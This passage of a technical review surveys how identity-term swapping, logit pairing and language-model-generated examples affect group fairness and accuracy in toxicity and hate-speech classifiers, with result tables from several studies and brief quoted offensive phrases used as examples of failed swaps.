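Garg and colleagues don't say how many copies of each comment they added. This was a problem for Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, four Carleton College students who repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*. They added all 34 variants of each comment in their main test and one random variant in a second. They also replaced the private forum data with Civil Comments. The exact figures deserve some caution because this is a student project, but the comparison between one copy and 34 is useful.

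| CTF gap | Baseline | One copy | All 34 copies | Logit pairing, λ = 1 | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real non-toxic comments | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Real non-toxic comments, held-out terms | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.035 |
| Non-toxic templates | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.164 | 0.102 | 0.041 |
| Toxic templates | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.023 |

Adding every copy cut the gap on real harmless comments by 63%, more than logit pairing with λ = 1 did. Adding one copy cut it by 13%, close to the 9% in the original experiment. The simplest explanation is that Garg and colleagues added only one or a few copies. This doesn't explain why the gap on non-toxic templates rose in their experiment but fell with both versions in the replication.

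More copies should help for two reasons. First, a single random copy of each comment leaves the toxicity rates of different terms uneven, as the example with seven terms showed. Second, more copies make comments with listed terms a larger share of the training set. If 2,000 of the 127,820 training comments contain a listed term, adding one copy of each raises their share from 1.6% to 3.1%. Adding all 34 copies raises it to 36%, so classifying these comments correctly reduces the training loss far more.

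If 31% of the 2,000 comments are toxic, adding every copy raises the toxic share of the whole training set from 9.6% to about 17%, which may make the classifier more likely to flag comments in general. Neither team trained a control classifier on unaltered duplicates of the identity comments, which would have separated the effect of swapping from that of repetition.

Logit pairing performed worse for Zeng and colleagues than in the original study. The true positive rate fell much more sharply as λ increased, and they concluded that their high-λ model had a small gap only because it labelled most comments non-toxic. They suspect the change of dataset caused this, since they trained on Wikipedia and tested on Civil Comments. A site that trains a classifier on public data and then applies it to its own users would face the same problem.

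Even the version with every copy wrongly scored "Some people are gay" at 0.99, the same as the baseline, although the average gap had fallen by more than half. The students also noticed that a program that matches words regardless of their meaning will turn "black car" into "transgender car".

### Swapping men and women

With only two groups, each term has one natural counterpart, so one swapped copy of a sentence covers every possible swap. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, swapped male and female words in about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. A classifier trained on the original tweets tended to label sentences like "You are a good woman" as sexist.

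They tested three kinds of network on 1,152 template sentences, in matched male and female pairs. Because the two halves are the same size, Dixon and colleagues' equality difference is simply the difference between the male and female error rates. The results are averages of ten runs:

| Network | ROC AUC, original tweets | ROC AUC, templates | Difference in false positive rate | Difference in false negative rate |
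|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.906 → 0.898 | 0.635 → 0.676 | 0.263 → 0.104 | 0.305 → 0.164 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 0.887 → 0.879 | 0.633 → 0.657 | 0.254 → 0.040 | 0.301 → 0.044 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.890 → 0.879 | 0.631 → 0.667 | 0.306 → 0.098 | 0.315 → 0.114 |

In the plain recurrent network, the difference in false positive rates fell from 25 percentage points to 4. These are much larger improvements than Garg and colleagues found, though the measures differ. Overall AUC fell by about 0.01 in all three networks. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a tweet that is sexist about women isn't always sexist when it is about men.

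A classifier can treat groups equally and still perform poorly. With template AUCs of about 0.66, the classifiers still struggled to tell abusive templates from friendly ones. Park and colleagues improved on this by first training on 60,000 tweets with less gender bias. Combining this step with swapping and with word vectors adjusted to remove gender stereotypes raised the attention network's template AUC to 0.912 but lowered its AUC on the original tweets to 0.855.

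### Longer lists of terms

The benefit extends poorly to unlisted terms, so some researchers have tried to generate the list automatically. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) did this at LinkedIn, starting with ten pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "christian" and "jewish", and using word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together.

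For each pair, the algorithm takes the ten nearest neighbours of each word and combines them into 100 candidate pairs. It then compares the 500 nearest neighbours of the two words in each candidate, and keeps the pair if at least 25% of all the words in the two sets appear in both. This produced sensible pairs such as "muslim" and "christian", but also some that make poor swaps, such as "homosexual" and "homosexuality" or "africa" and "zimbabwe".

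The researchers trained convolutional networks on the Wikipedia comments and on a small set of posts from a white supremacist forum. They augmented the training data with the generated pairs, using both copies with swapped terms and copies with some terms blanked out.

| Method | ROC AUC, Wikipedia | CTF gap, Wikipedia | ROC AUC, hate forum | CTF gap, hate forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.959 | 0.0084 | 0.828 | 0.067 |
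| Augmentation, ten pairs | 0.958 | 0.0086 | 0.816 | 0.057 |
| Augmentation, generated pairs | 0.957 | 0.0045 | 0.806 | 0.031 |
| Blindness, generated terms | 0.956 | 0.0000 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |
| Logit pairing, generated pairs | 0.949 | 0.0008 | 0.811 | 0.012 |

Augmentation with the longer list roughly halved the gap on both datasets, while augmentation with ten pairs had no effect on Wikipedia and reduced the gap slightly on the forum posts. The test favours the longer list, though, because Wadhwa and colleagues measured the gap with the same generated pairs they used in training. Their measurements also aren't comparable with the gap of 0.140 that Garg and colleagues reported, because they include swaps as mild as "he" for "she" and don't appear to be limited to short comments.

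They report that all the methods preserved accuracy and AUC. On Wikipedia, this is a fair claim for augmentation, which lost 0.002, about the size of the sampling error, but it is harder to accept for logit pairing, which lost 0.010. The forum results are weak evidence either way, because the test set has only 478 posts and the sampling error is around 0.02. When they raised both penalty weights to 5 on the forum data, the CTF gap almost vanished, but AUC fell to 0.65.

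Augmentation and logit pairing had opposite effects on accuracy by class, a difference that AUC does not show. On Wikipedia, augmentation with the generated pairs raised the share of toxic comments caught from 82.7% to 85.2%, but lowered the share of harmless comments correctly passed from 92.6% to 91.4%. This meant about 720 more false alarms on a test set with 57,735 harmless comments. Logit pairing caught only 73.3% of toxic comments but passed 94.6% of harmless ones. The rise in flagging after augmentation would be expected if the copies increased the toxic share of the training data.

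Klu and Sethi took their replacement terms from TIDAL, the large lexicon they also used for rebalancing. Its size is a little misleading, because about 13,800 of its 15,123 terms concern race, nationality or ethnicity, compared with 355 for religion, and roughly two thirds of all its terms are compounds such as "trans folks". For each labelled term in a Civil Comments example, they made five copies of the example, replacing the term with the least similar ones from the same identity group, as measured by word vectors. Distant replacements give the classifier more varied examples than near-synonyms would.

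This produced higher AUCs and more even results across groups on template sentences than any other version they trained, including those with added Wikipedia text. They show these results only in a chart and don't report AUC for real comments. Still, the extra terms seem to have helped without the loss of overall performance that came with their version of rebalancing.

The lexicon helped less with logit pairing. Klu and Sethi measured how often a classifier's decision changed when they altered the identity term. Compared with the original model, swapping terms from the lexicon raised the overall rate by 0.34 percentage points, and deleting them raised it by 0.08 points. The rate clearly fell only for the category "homosexual", by 0.30 points with swapping and 0.74 points with deletion. The software they used allows one copy per comment, which they suggest is too few for swapping to work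 well.

### Tests on fine-tuned transformers

The experiments so far used small networks that learned about toxicity mostly from the training comments. Pretrained models might need fewer copies with swapped identity terms, or the copies might affect them differently.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT with logit pairing and varied the rule for choosing swaps. Their preferred rule keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2, an early language model, assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. This is meant to pair sentences only where the two groups are interchangeable, and to exclude stereotypes about one group that make no sense when applied to another.

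They used about 27,600 posts from Gab, a far-right social network, and 10,900 from the forum Stormfront. F1 for hate speech depended heavily on the rule:

| Method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 73.3 | 78.5 |
| Blindness | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| Logit pairing, swaps within the same category | 62.1 | 80.3 |
| Logit pairing, random words as replacements | 66.5 | 80.6 |
| Logit pairing, only probable swaps | 73.3 | 82.0 |

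Swapping one race for another, or one religion for another, lowered the score on Gab by 11 points. Keeping only probable swaps did not lower the Gab score, and it raised the Stormfront score by 3.5 points. It also made the false positive rate on harmless New York Times sentences more even across identity terms, reducing its standard deviation from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab model and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront model.

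Random replacement words did almost as well on that last measure, with 2.7 and 1.6, so choosing swaps carefully may matter more for accuracy than for evenness. The rule is only a rough guide to meaning. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared pairs of candidate swaps themselves and agreed with the rule 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Bauer and colleagues tried the same probability rule in 2025 on BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, but added the copies to the training data instead of using logit pairing. They compared it with a dictionary that restricts swaps to terms of the same category and part of speech. Both methods made mistakes. The dictionary turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina", and the probability rule allowed "coming out as young".

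Both the dictionary and the probability rule raised overall accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, perhaps partly because the models had more training data. On non-toxic templates, the CTF gap fell from 0.36 to 0.003 with the dictionary and 0.001 with the probability rule. On toxic templates, it grew from 0.11 to 0.28 with the dictionary and 0.20 with the probability rule.

This may be because the augmented models caught only about 80% of offensive posts, compared with 91% for the original, while recall on acceptable posts rose from 72% to more than 80%. A model that flags nearly everything offensive will flag most versions of a toxic template, but one that flags less may catch "destroy [identity]" for some groups and miss it for others. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise, which could also have contributed.

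A larger set of tests from the same year found a more serious problem. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on comments about race, gender and religion. They gave the augmented models the same number of training examples as the ordinary ones, so extra data can't explain the results. For comments about Black and white people in Civil Comments, they found these changes, in percentages and percentage points:

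| Model | Accuracy | Change in score after a swap | Difference in false positive rate | Difference in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on race only | 78.4 → 76.8 | 3.2 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 10.0 → 18.5 |
| BERT, trained on all three | 78.3 → 78.1 | 4.0 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 6.4 | 8.4 → 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, trained on race only | 78.5 → 76.8 | 2.6 → 0.8 | 2.8 → 6.4 | 15.5 → 15.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three | 78.9 → 77.8 | 4.1 → 1.1 | 2.2 → 5.9 | 13.6 → 18.8 |

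After augmentation, swapping "black" for "white" hardly changed the scores, as intended, but the gap in error rates between real comments about the two groups widened. On Jigsaw's data, the difference in false positive rates for race also widened in all four models. A single result like this could be due to the random seed, since Baldini and colleagues found that such gaps vary considerably between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for eight results in the same direction, although the models share their test comments.

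A likely explanation is that real comments about Black and white people differ in more than the identity term. If a model scores comments about one group too low because the abuse is subtler, a bias towards high scores for that group's name partly offsets this error. Swapping removes the bias, so the error is no longer offset. Chen and colleagues found this kind of offset between men and women in their BERT model.

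The results for gender and religion were less consistent. In the BERT model trained only on gender, the difference in false negative rates between men and women fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points, while the difference in false positive rates rose from almost zero to 2.0. Accuracy on Civil Comments fell for every model and every kind of identity, by 0.03 to 1.75 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not ROC AUC or PR AUC, so part of that fall could come from scores shifting around the threshold rather than from worse ranking.

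These transformers are small by current standards. With large language models that are instructed to classify text, researchers have used swaps mainly as a test. Wang and Song found that false positive gaps between groups shrank when the wording was otherwise identical, which leaves a smaller gap for swapped training data to correct. Some of the remaining false positives are unrelated to the group named. For example, MiniMax, one of their four models, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it.

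## When the swapped sentence should not keep its label

Counterfactual augmentation assumes that a comment deserves the same label whichever group it names. This is true of "Some people are gay" but not of "That's so gay". People online often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" that way, so changing the sentence to "That's so straight" and keeping the toxic label adds a mislabeled example to the training data. Garg and colleagues call such a sentence an asymmetric counterfactual.

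Copies with the wrong label also change how the classifier scores the original sentence. Suppose the training data has 100 comments of the form "That's so [term]". Twenty contain "gay" and are toxic, and 80 contain other terms and are harmless. Before augmentation, the score that minimises training loss for "That's so gay" is close to 1. If the program adds every possible copy, each term appears in 100 comments, 20 of them labelled toxic, and the classifier minimises its loss by scoring every version at 0.2. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss all 20 insults.

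### Five kinds of failed swap

| Kind of failure | Original | Swapped copy | Is the old label still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult tied to one group | "That's so gay" | "That's so straight" | No, the copy is mostly harmless |
| Stereotype | A demand that Mexicans go back to their countries | The same demand about women | No, the attack no longer makes sense |
| Phrases with different histories | "black power" | "white power" | No, the copy is a racist slogan |
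| Word with another meaning | "black car" | "transgender car" | Usually, but the copy is nonsense |
| Broken grammar or absurdity | "pitiful immigrant" (in Dutch) | "pitiful Turkish" | Usually, but nobody would write it |

Swapping the identity term can remove an insult that is tied to one group, and slurs are the extreme case. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, left toxic comments out of their tests because many were toxic only because of a slur, and replacing it often made them harmless. A swap can also create an insult. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, describe a comment that opens with "You boys". Many raters did not think that a version opening with "You Hindus" had to be treated the same, since that form of address can sound mocking.

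Swaps involving stereotypes are harder to judge. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, argue against swapping "Muslim" for "Jew" in a hateful sentence about terrorism, because people do not usually apply that stereotype to Jews. The swap changes the meaning, but calling Jews terrorists is still an attack. The sentence would therefore keep its toxic label, and augmentation requires only that the label stay the same.

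Nonsense copies do less damage, because their labels are mostly correct, but they add noise and use up training examples on sentences that no user will post. Some are grammatical but false. Dorner and colleagues' word lists turned "white house" into "black house" and made Barack Obama white. Others sound odd because people rarely name the majority group. Fryer and colleagues point out that a writer who means most athletes writes "athletes", so "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind. Their swaps produced a usable sentence for 16 of 20 comments about Islam but only 7 of 20 about transgender people.

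How often a swap changes the correct label depends on the comments. Dorner and colleagues showed crowdworkers 240 pairs of comments, made by swapping words in Civil Comments between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people. For 97.5% of the pairs, most of the nine workers thought it would be unfair to delete one version and keep the other. In a broader sample of 500 pairs, which included rewrites by language models and swaps between different kinds of identity, the figure was 78.8%. Most comments in Civil Comments are harmless, so both percentages probably overstate how often a toxic comment should keep its label after a swap.

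### Attacks that depend on the group

Some attacks contain no swear word or threat, and the only sign of toxicity is the group they name. A classifier that has learned to ignore the name can't recognise these attacks. This is partly why strong logit pairing lowered recall in Garg and colleagues' experiment, where 27 of the 83 newly missed toxic comments had an asymmetric counterfactual.

One precaution is to swap terms only in harmless comments. With a list of 35 terms, an attack that works against only one group produces 34 copies wrongly labeled toxic, while a harmless sentence with the same wording produces only one wrong label among its 34 copies. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a version of their model with the pairing penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, expecting it to still score toxic comments differently when the identity term changed.

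Restricting pairing to harmless comments mostly failed to preserve the classifier's sensitivity to swaps in toxic ones. On real toxic comments, the average change in score after a swap was 0.241 for the baseline, 0.010 with pairing on all comments, and 0.029 with pairing on harmless comments only. This is because the network represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same list in every comment. If training makes "gay" and "straight" nearly identical in harmless sentences, they are nearly identical in insults too. The average cosine similarity between identity terms (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction) rose from 0.25 in the baseline to 0.81 with the restricted penalty at its strongest setting, compared with 0.87 for the unrestricted penalty. The restriction also does nothing about "black power", which is harmless until the swap turns it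 into "white power".

BERT represents a word differently depending on the sentence, so it could in principle treat "gay" differently in insults. The restriction still reduced accuracy when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried it on BERT in 2021. F1 for hate speech fell from 73.3 to 70.0 on posts from Gab and from 78.5 to 77.6 on posts from Stormfront.

Both teams tested the restriction with logit pairing, and augmentation might behave differently. In the earlier seven-term example from the Wikipedia data, copying only the harmless comments would lower the toxicity rate for "gay" from 58% to about 21%, and for "heterosexual" from 6% to 0.2%. The remaining difference would let the classifier keep some of what it had learned about attacks on gay people, but also some of its bias.

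### More consistent on harmless sentences, less on toxic ones

Short templates such as "destroy [identity]" are equally toxic for every group, so a classifier should score them the same. Yet in the Dutch experiment by Bauer and colleagues, augmentation widened the gap between groups on these templates.

Besides the dictionary and the probability rule, Bauer and colleagues tried two sets of copies written by a large language model. The model chose the replacement terms freely for one set and was given their list of 85 terms for the other. They computed the gap from predicted labels, so a value of 0.25 means about a quarter of swaps changed the classifier's decision.

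| Identity | Harmless, original model | Toxic, original model | Toxic, dictionary | Toxic, probability rule | Toxic, free choice | Toxic, listed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Skin colour | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ideology | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
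| Age | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Sexuality | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| All terms | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

On harmless templates, no augmented model had a gap above 0.02 in any category. On toxic templates, the gap grew in every category except skin colour, where all four methods reduced it. The change was clearest for religion, where the original model changed its decision on 2% of swaps and the augmented models on 20% to 25%. Averaging the harmless and toxic templates hides the increase on toxic templates, because the average gap fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16.

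False labels may explain some of the damage. Bauer and colleagues give the example "all Moroccans should go back to their country", a demand this minority often faces in the Netherlands. Their dictionary would allow a copy about Germans with the same offensive label, while the probability rule is supposed to prefer a copy about Turks. The rule had the smaller toxic gap overall, but it also let through ungrammatical wording such as "pitiful Turkish".

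Overall F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 with the dictionary and with the probability rule. The reported figure for both language-model methods is 0.61, but it appears to have been averaged differently. It is the unweighted average of those models' F1 scores on the dataset's four classes (appropriate, inappropriate, offensive and violent), and by that measure all five models score between 0.61 and 0.63. The dictionary and the probability rule raised F1 by about 0.04 on the two common classes, appropriate and offensive, and lowered it slightly on the two rare ones.

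### Describing a group and attacking it

Swapping can also weaken a classifier's response to other features that occur more often with some groups. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues studied one such feature, the intent of the comment, in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (2021). They call a comment directed if it targets a person or group, and descriptive if it reports something about them. Raters considered their directed example, "Seeking transgender rights is extreme", toxic and their descriptive example, "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists", harmless. Perspective classified both as toxic.

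If most comments about women in the training data are directed and most comments about men are descriptive, a model trained to treat the two groups alike may also learn to ignore the difference in intent, which it needs to recognise attacks.

To prevent this, Balashankar and colleagues extended Dixon and colleagues' templates to vary the group and the intent separately, producing 130,721 sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments with a penalty for changing its score when the group changed and a reward for changing it when the intent changed. They also weighted some examples more heavily so that each intent was equally common for each group. They trained the model ten times and compared the results with those of an ordinary BERT and a model that used the same templates but penalised only differences between groups.

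The method improved overall AUC by 0.52% over ordinary BERT, and AUC for individual groups by 1.98% to 6.98%. The largest gain was for comments about Black people. The gains were statistically significant for Black people, Muslims, Jewish people and men. Removing any of the method's three parts made the results worse, and removing the penalty for group differences worsened them most.

The swap-only model is the more important comparison here because it had the same extra sentences. Compared with that model, the full method improved AUC on descriptive comments for every group, but on directed comments it did worse for women, LGBT people and disabled people. Even a method that rewards attention to intent was thus less accurate on some of the comments that attack these groups. The breakdown is approximate because Balashankar and colleagues sorted the real comments by intent using a classifier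 with 94.3% accuracy.

### Edits that flip the label

In research on training data, "counterfactual" can also mean a label-flipping edit, which is nearly the opposite of an identity swap. An identity swap turns the sexist sentence "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" into "Men shouldn't be allowed to vote" and keeps the toxic label, which teaches the classifier that the group doesn't matter. A label-flipping edit makes the sentence harmless with the smallest possible change, for example "Children shouldn't be allowed to vote", and labels it non-toxic. This teaches the classifier that the changed word, "women", determines the label.

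Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether such edits make classifiers flag more harmless mentions of identity groups. They used edits that crowdworkers and experts had written for earlier studies. Edits made up about half of the new training set for hate speech and a quarter of the one for sexism. The sexism edits were all non-sexist versions of sexist posts. They trained BERT and a logistic regression model with and without the edits, then tested them on tweets containing identity terms and on HateCheck.

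| Task and test set | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1, average of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, tweets | Logistic regression | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, tweets | Logistic regression | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
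| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

The false positive rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons, even though F1 improved in all of them, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would miss the harm. Part of the rise may have little to do with identity terms, because the edited data made the models flag more text in general. Sen and colleagues did not report AUC or compare these results with harmless posts that mention no group, so the size of the identity bias is uncertain.

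The exception was BERT on HateCheck's hate speech tests, where false positives fell by two thirds. BERT improved on sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most of the hate speech edits (55%) changed a word that expresses feeling, such as "hate" or "love", and kept the group the same. Those edits train the classifier to use what the writer says about the group.

One possible remedy is to mix different kinds of edits. Sen and colleagues trained separate models on edits to identity or gender words, on other edits such as adding "not", and on an equal mix. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rates with edits to identity or gender words. For hate speech, the mix lowered that rate without lowering F1. On the tweets, no kind of edit was clearly best. On posts from the same source as the sexism training data, BERT's false positive rate was 0.29 with gender-word edits, 0.27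 with other edits and 0.25 with the mix, which was still above the 0.21 with no edits.

### Choosing which swaps to keep

Restricted swap lists are the easiest safeguard for identity swaps, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' tests, swaps within the same category lowered F1 on Gab but raised it on Stormfront. Allowing only the ten terms with the most similar word vectors lowered F1 by 5 points on Gab and raised it by less than 1 on Stormfront. Such lists prevent many absurd sentences, but they would still turn "black power" into "white power", because "black" and "white" are the same kind of term.

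Human writers can fix the grammar. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 human rewrites that change a person's gender, race or age, and used them to train a model to do the same. When Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, for instance, the pronouns change throughout the passage, although the facts become false. A rewritten training example still keeps its old label, so better grammar does not solve the problem of asymmetric insults.

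The probability rule is a more direct attempt to remove them, and it relies on GPT-2 to identify which group a stereotype is about. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues checked this with 500 posts in which GPT-2 gave the original term the highest probability. Human judges who saw each post with the term blanked out picked the right one from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the posts did contain strong clues about the group.

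In the 2021 experiments, the rule preserved or improved F1. The 2020 version lowered F1 on Stormfront, though by less than the other ways of choosing swaps did. Using an older kind of network, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues got an F1 of 53.4 without any correction, 49.6 with the rule, and about 47 with either same-category swaps or swaps in harmless posts only.

The researchers did not show, for either version, that the classifier still distinguished groups where it should. In 2020, they expected swaps to change scores more in stereotypical sentences than in neutral templates, but the average change was 0.04 for both. In the 2021 paper, they counted a small change on stereotypical sentences as a good result. The rule also blocks only copies that are less probable than the original, so it lets a copy through when the swap turns an unusual harmless sentence into a common insult.

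Asking people about each pair avoids this problem but costs money. Dorner and colleagues paid $0.83 for 11 judgements. At that rate, one judgement for each of their 100,000 training pairs would have cost about $7,500, and nine for each about $68,000. They labelled 5,490 pairs instead and trained a BERT model to predict the labels of the rest. At its standard threshold, the model identified only 29% of the pairs that people thought could receive different treatment, and it wrongly rejected about 5% of the others.

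They then used the pairs to train a toxicity classifier with logit pairing:

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same decision on pairs that people considered equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No pairing | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Word swaps, 50 terms | 87.1 | 92.8 |
| Word swaps, longer list | 87.2 | 95.8 |
| All pairs, including model rewrites | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| The same pairs after filtering | 85.9 | 97.4 |

Filtering made no clear difference. Dorner and colleagues suggest that even a perfect filter might not help much, because most of the pairs were already valid. When they added 10,000 deliberately bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one, the filter raised balanced accuracy from 71.1 to 79.3. This is weak evidence, because the unfiltered figure varied widely between runs (its 95% interval is ±17.4). Recovering a few attacks like "That's so gay" would also barely change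 balanced accuracy over all comments, and they did not test those attacks separately.

Human judgements are also less stable than the majority votes suggest. Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 pairs that one worker had considered equivalent and the filter was unsure about, and the majority reversed the label for 47% of them. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) gathered new judgements on pairs from the same collection and found significant differences between demographic groups of annotators, though it deliberately favoured pairs that people disagreed about. A developer who relies on human review therefore also has to decide whose judgement of equivalence to use.

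## Using language models to write the added examples

A word-swapping program turns "My Muslim friend went to mosque" into "My Hindu friend went to mosque". A language model can also change the last word and write "My Hindu friend went to temple", an example from Sturman and colleagues. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues discarded implausible swaps, but a language model can often repair them.

A language model can also write entirely new sentences, not just variations of existing comments. Swapping identity terms cannot produce a recipe request that mentions an identity group unless the training data already contains one. Developers can ask the model for toxic and harmless examples in any proportion, whereas Wikipedia articles supply only harmless ones.

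More natural training examples don't necessarily make a classifier treat groups more equally. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between male and female examples. Training on text rewritten by a language model reduced the difference to 1.9 points, while training on text with the gendered words swapped reduced it to 0.7. The paper still recommends rewriting because it produces more varied sentences.

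### From prompt to label

The most detailed experiment with generated text concerns safety classifiers, which check what people type into a language model and what the model writes back. Many of these inputs are requests for a poem, an email or some advice, and they look little like forum comments. Sturman and colleagues, most of them at Google, produced suitable examples in five steps:

1. They gave PaLM, a Google language model, a written policy on one kind of harm and asked it for requests that break the policy. Each request had to contain a placeholder for a social group and ask for a particular kind of text, such as a tweet or a user manual. PaLM also had to explain why each request broke the policy.
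2. They asked for harmless requests with the same placeholder, on topics such as hobbies, food and travel, and filled in the placeholders with different groups.
3. They relabelled OpenAI's public moderation dataset to match their own policies, then had PaLM rewrite its texts for other groups. The instructions included a few pairs of sentences as examples.
4. They gave each rewritten text the label of its original.
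5. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model, correct mistakes and flag sentences that no longer made sense with the new group. People reviewed the flagged sentences before removing any.

The groups covered race and ethnicity, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. Each text about one group had the same number of counterparts for every other group in its category. For example, a harmful request about Muslims came with equally harmful requests about Jews, Hindus, atheists and others, so no religion appeared more often in harmful text than another.

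The filter in the fifth step removed only 43 of about 16,000 examples, or 0.3%. It probably removed "How can I find a cool straight bar?", a rewrite of a question about LGBTQ+ bars, because asking for a "straight bar" can sound exclusionary. Dorner and colleagues' crowdworkers rejected a larger share of pairs, though they judged different texts. Sturman and colleagues did not report how often people would have rejected an example that the filter passed.

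Some of the sample pairs in the instructions to the language model are poor. One replaces "heterosexual" with "straight", which names the same group. Another replaces "girl" with "masculine person" in a slangy remark where nobody would use that phrase. A third produces "Indigenous people will dominate the world in a century. Sieg!", which keeps a Nazi slogan that no longer fits the speaker. A model that imitates these examples will produce some of the same nonsense as swapping words from a list.

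Labels are even less reliable when the model has to edit text so that its label changes. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, asked language models to make small edits that would turn hateful or sexist text harmless, or harmless text hateful. They checked 100 edits from each model for each task by hand. In 42% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits and 14% of its sexism edits, the correct label had not changed. Two older or smaller models did much worse. Edits made up half of the hate speech training set, so with ChatGPT's edits about a fifth of the labels in that set would have been wrong.

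A RoBERTa classifier trained on that set still did better on unfamiliar datasets than one trained without edits, though not as well as one trained on human edits. Newer language models probably make fewer such mistakes. But Sen and colleagues also noticed a risk that better instruction-following wouldn't remove. An easy way to make a sentence hateful is to add an identity word, and training on many such edits could strengthen the link between identity words and hate. The researchers did not measure false positives by group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

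### A small model on top of fixed classifiers

Sturman and colleagues wanted to correct classifiers that they could not retrain. They fed the scores from three existing classifiers, the public model Detoxify and two internal Google models, into a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. This ensemble took 34 scores for each text and produced four, for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

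The ensemble takes the underlying classifiers' scores as input, not the text, so it can learn how much weight to give each score but nothing about the words themselves. It can tell a sentence about gay people from one about straight people only if the classifiers score them differently. In the first version, the "identity attack" and "sensitive topic" scores accounted for 32.5% and 39% of the hate prediction. Both varied considerably between groups on harmless text, with "identity attack", for example, much higher for text about Black people. After the correction, the ensemble relied less on these two scores and more on others that varied less.

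The correction combined the swapped copies with a method called Fair Data Reweighting, which gives extra weight to groups that the first version scored badly. The researchers calculated that version's average score for each group on held-out text, separately for safe and unsafe examples. The error for group i, written Lᵢ, is the average score on safe text, or one minus the average score on unsafe text. The method then draws extra training examples, taking a share pᵢ from each group:

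pᵢ = exp(β · Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · Lⱼ)

The setting β controls how strongly the draw favours the groups with the largest errors. Suppose three groups have average scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 on safe text. With β = 1, the first group supplies 38% of the extra safe examples, hardly more than an equal share. With β = 10 it supplies 82%, and with β = 50 it supplies almost all of them.

A second setting, λ, determines how much the extra examples count. The safe draw and the unsafe draw each contain as many examples as the training set, and each has its own λ. An extra example counts as much as an ordinary one at λ = 1 and a hundredth as much at λ = 0.01. A high λ pushes the model towards equal scores but may reduce its accuracy on ordinary text.

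The corrected ensemble differed from the first version as follows:

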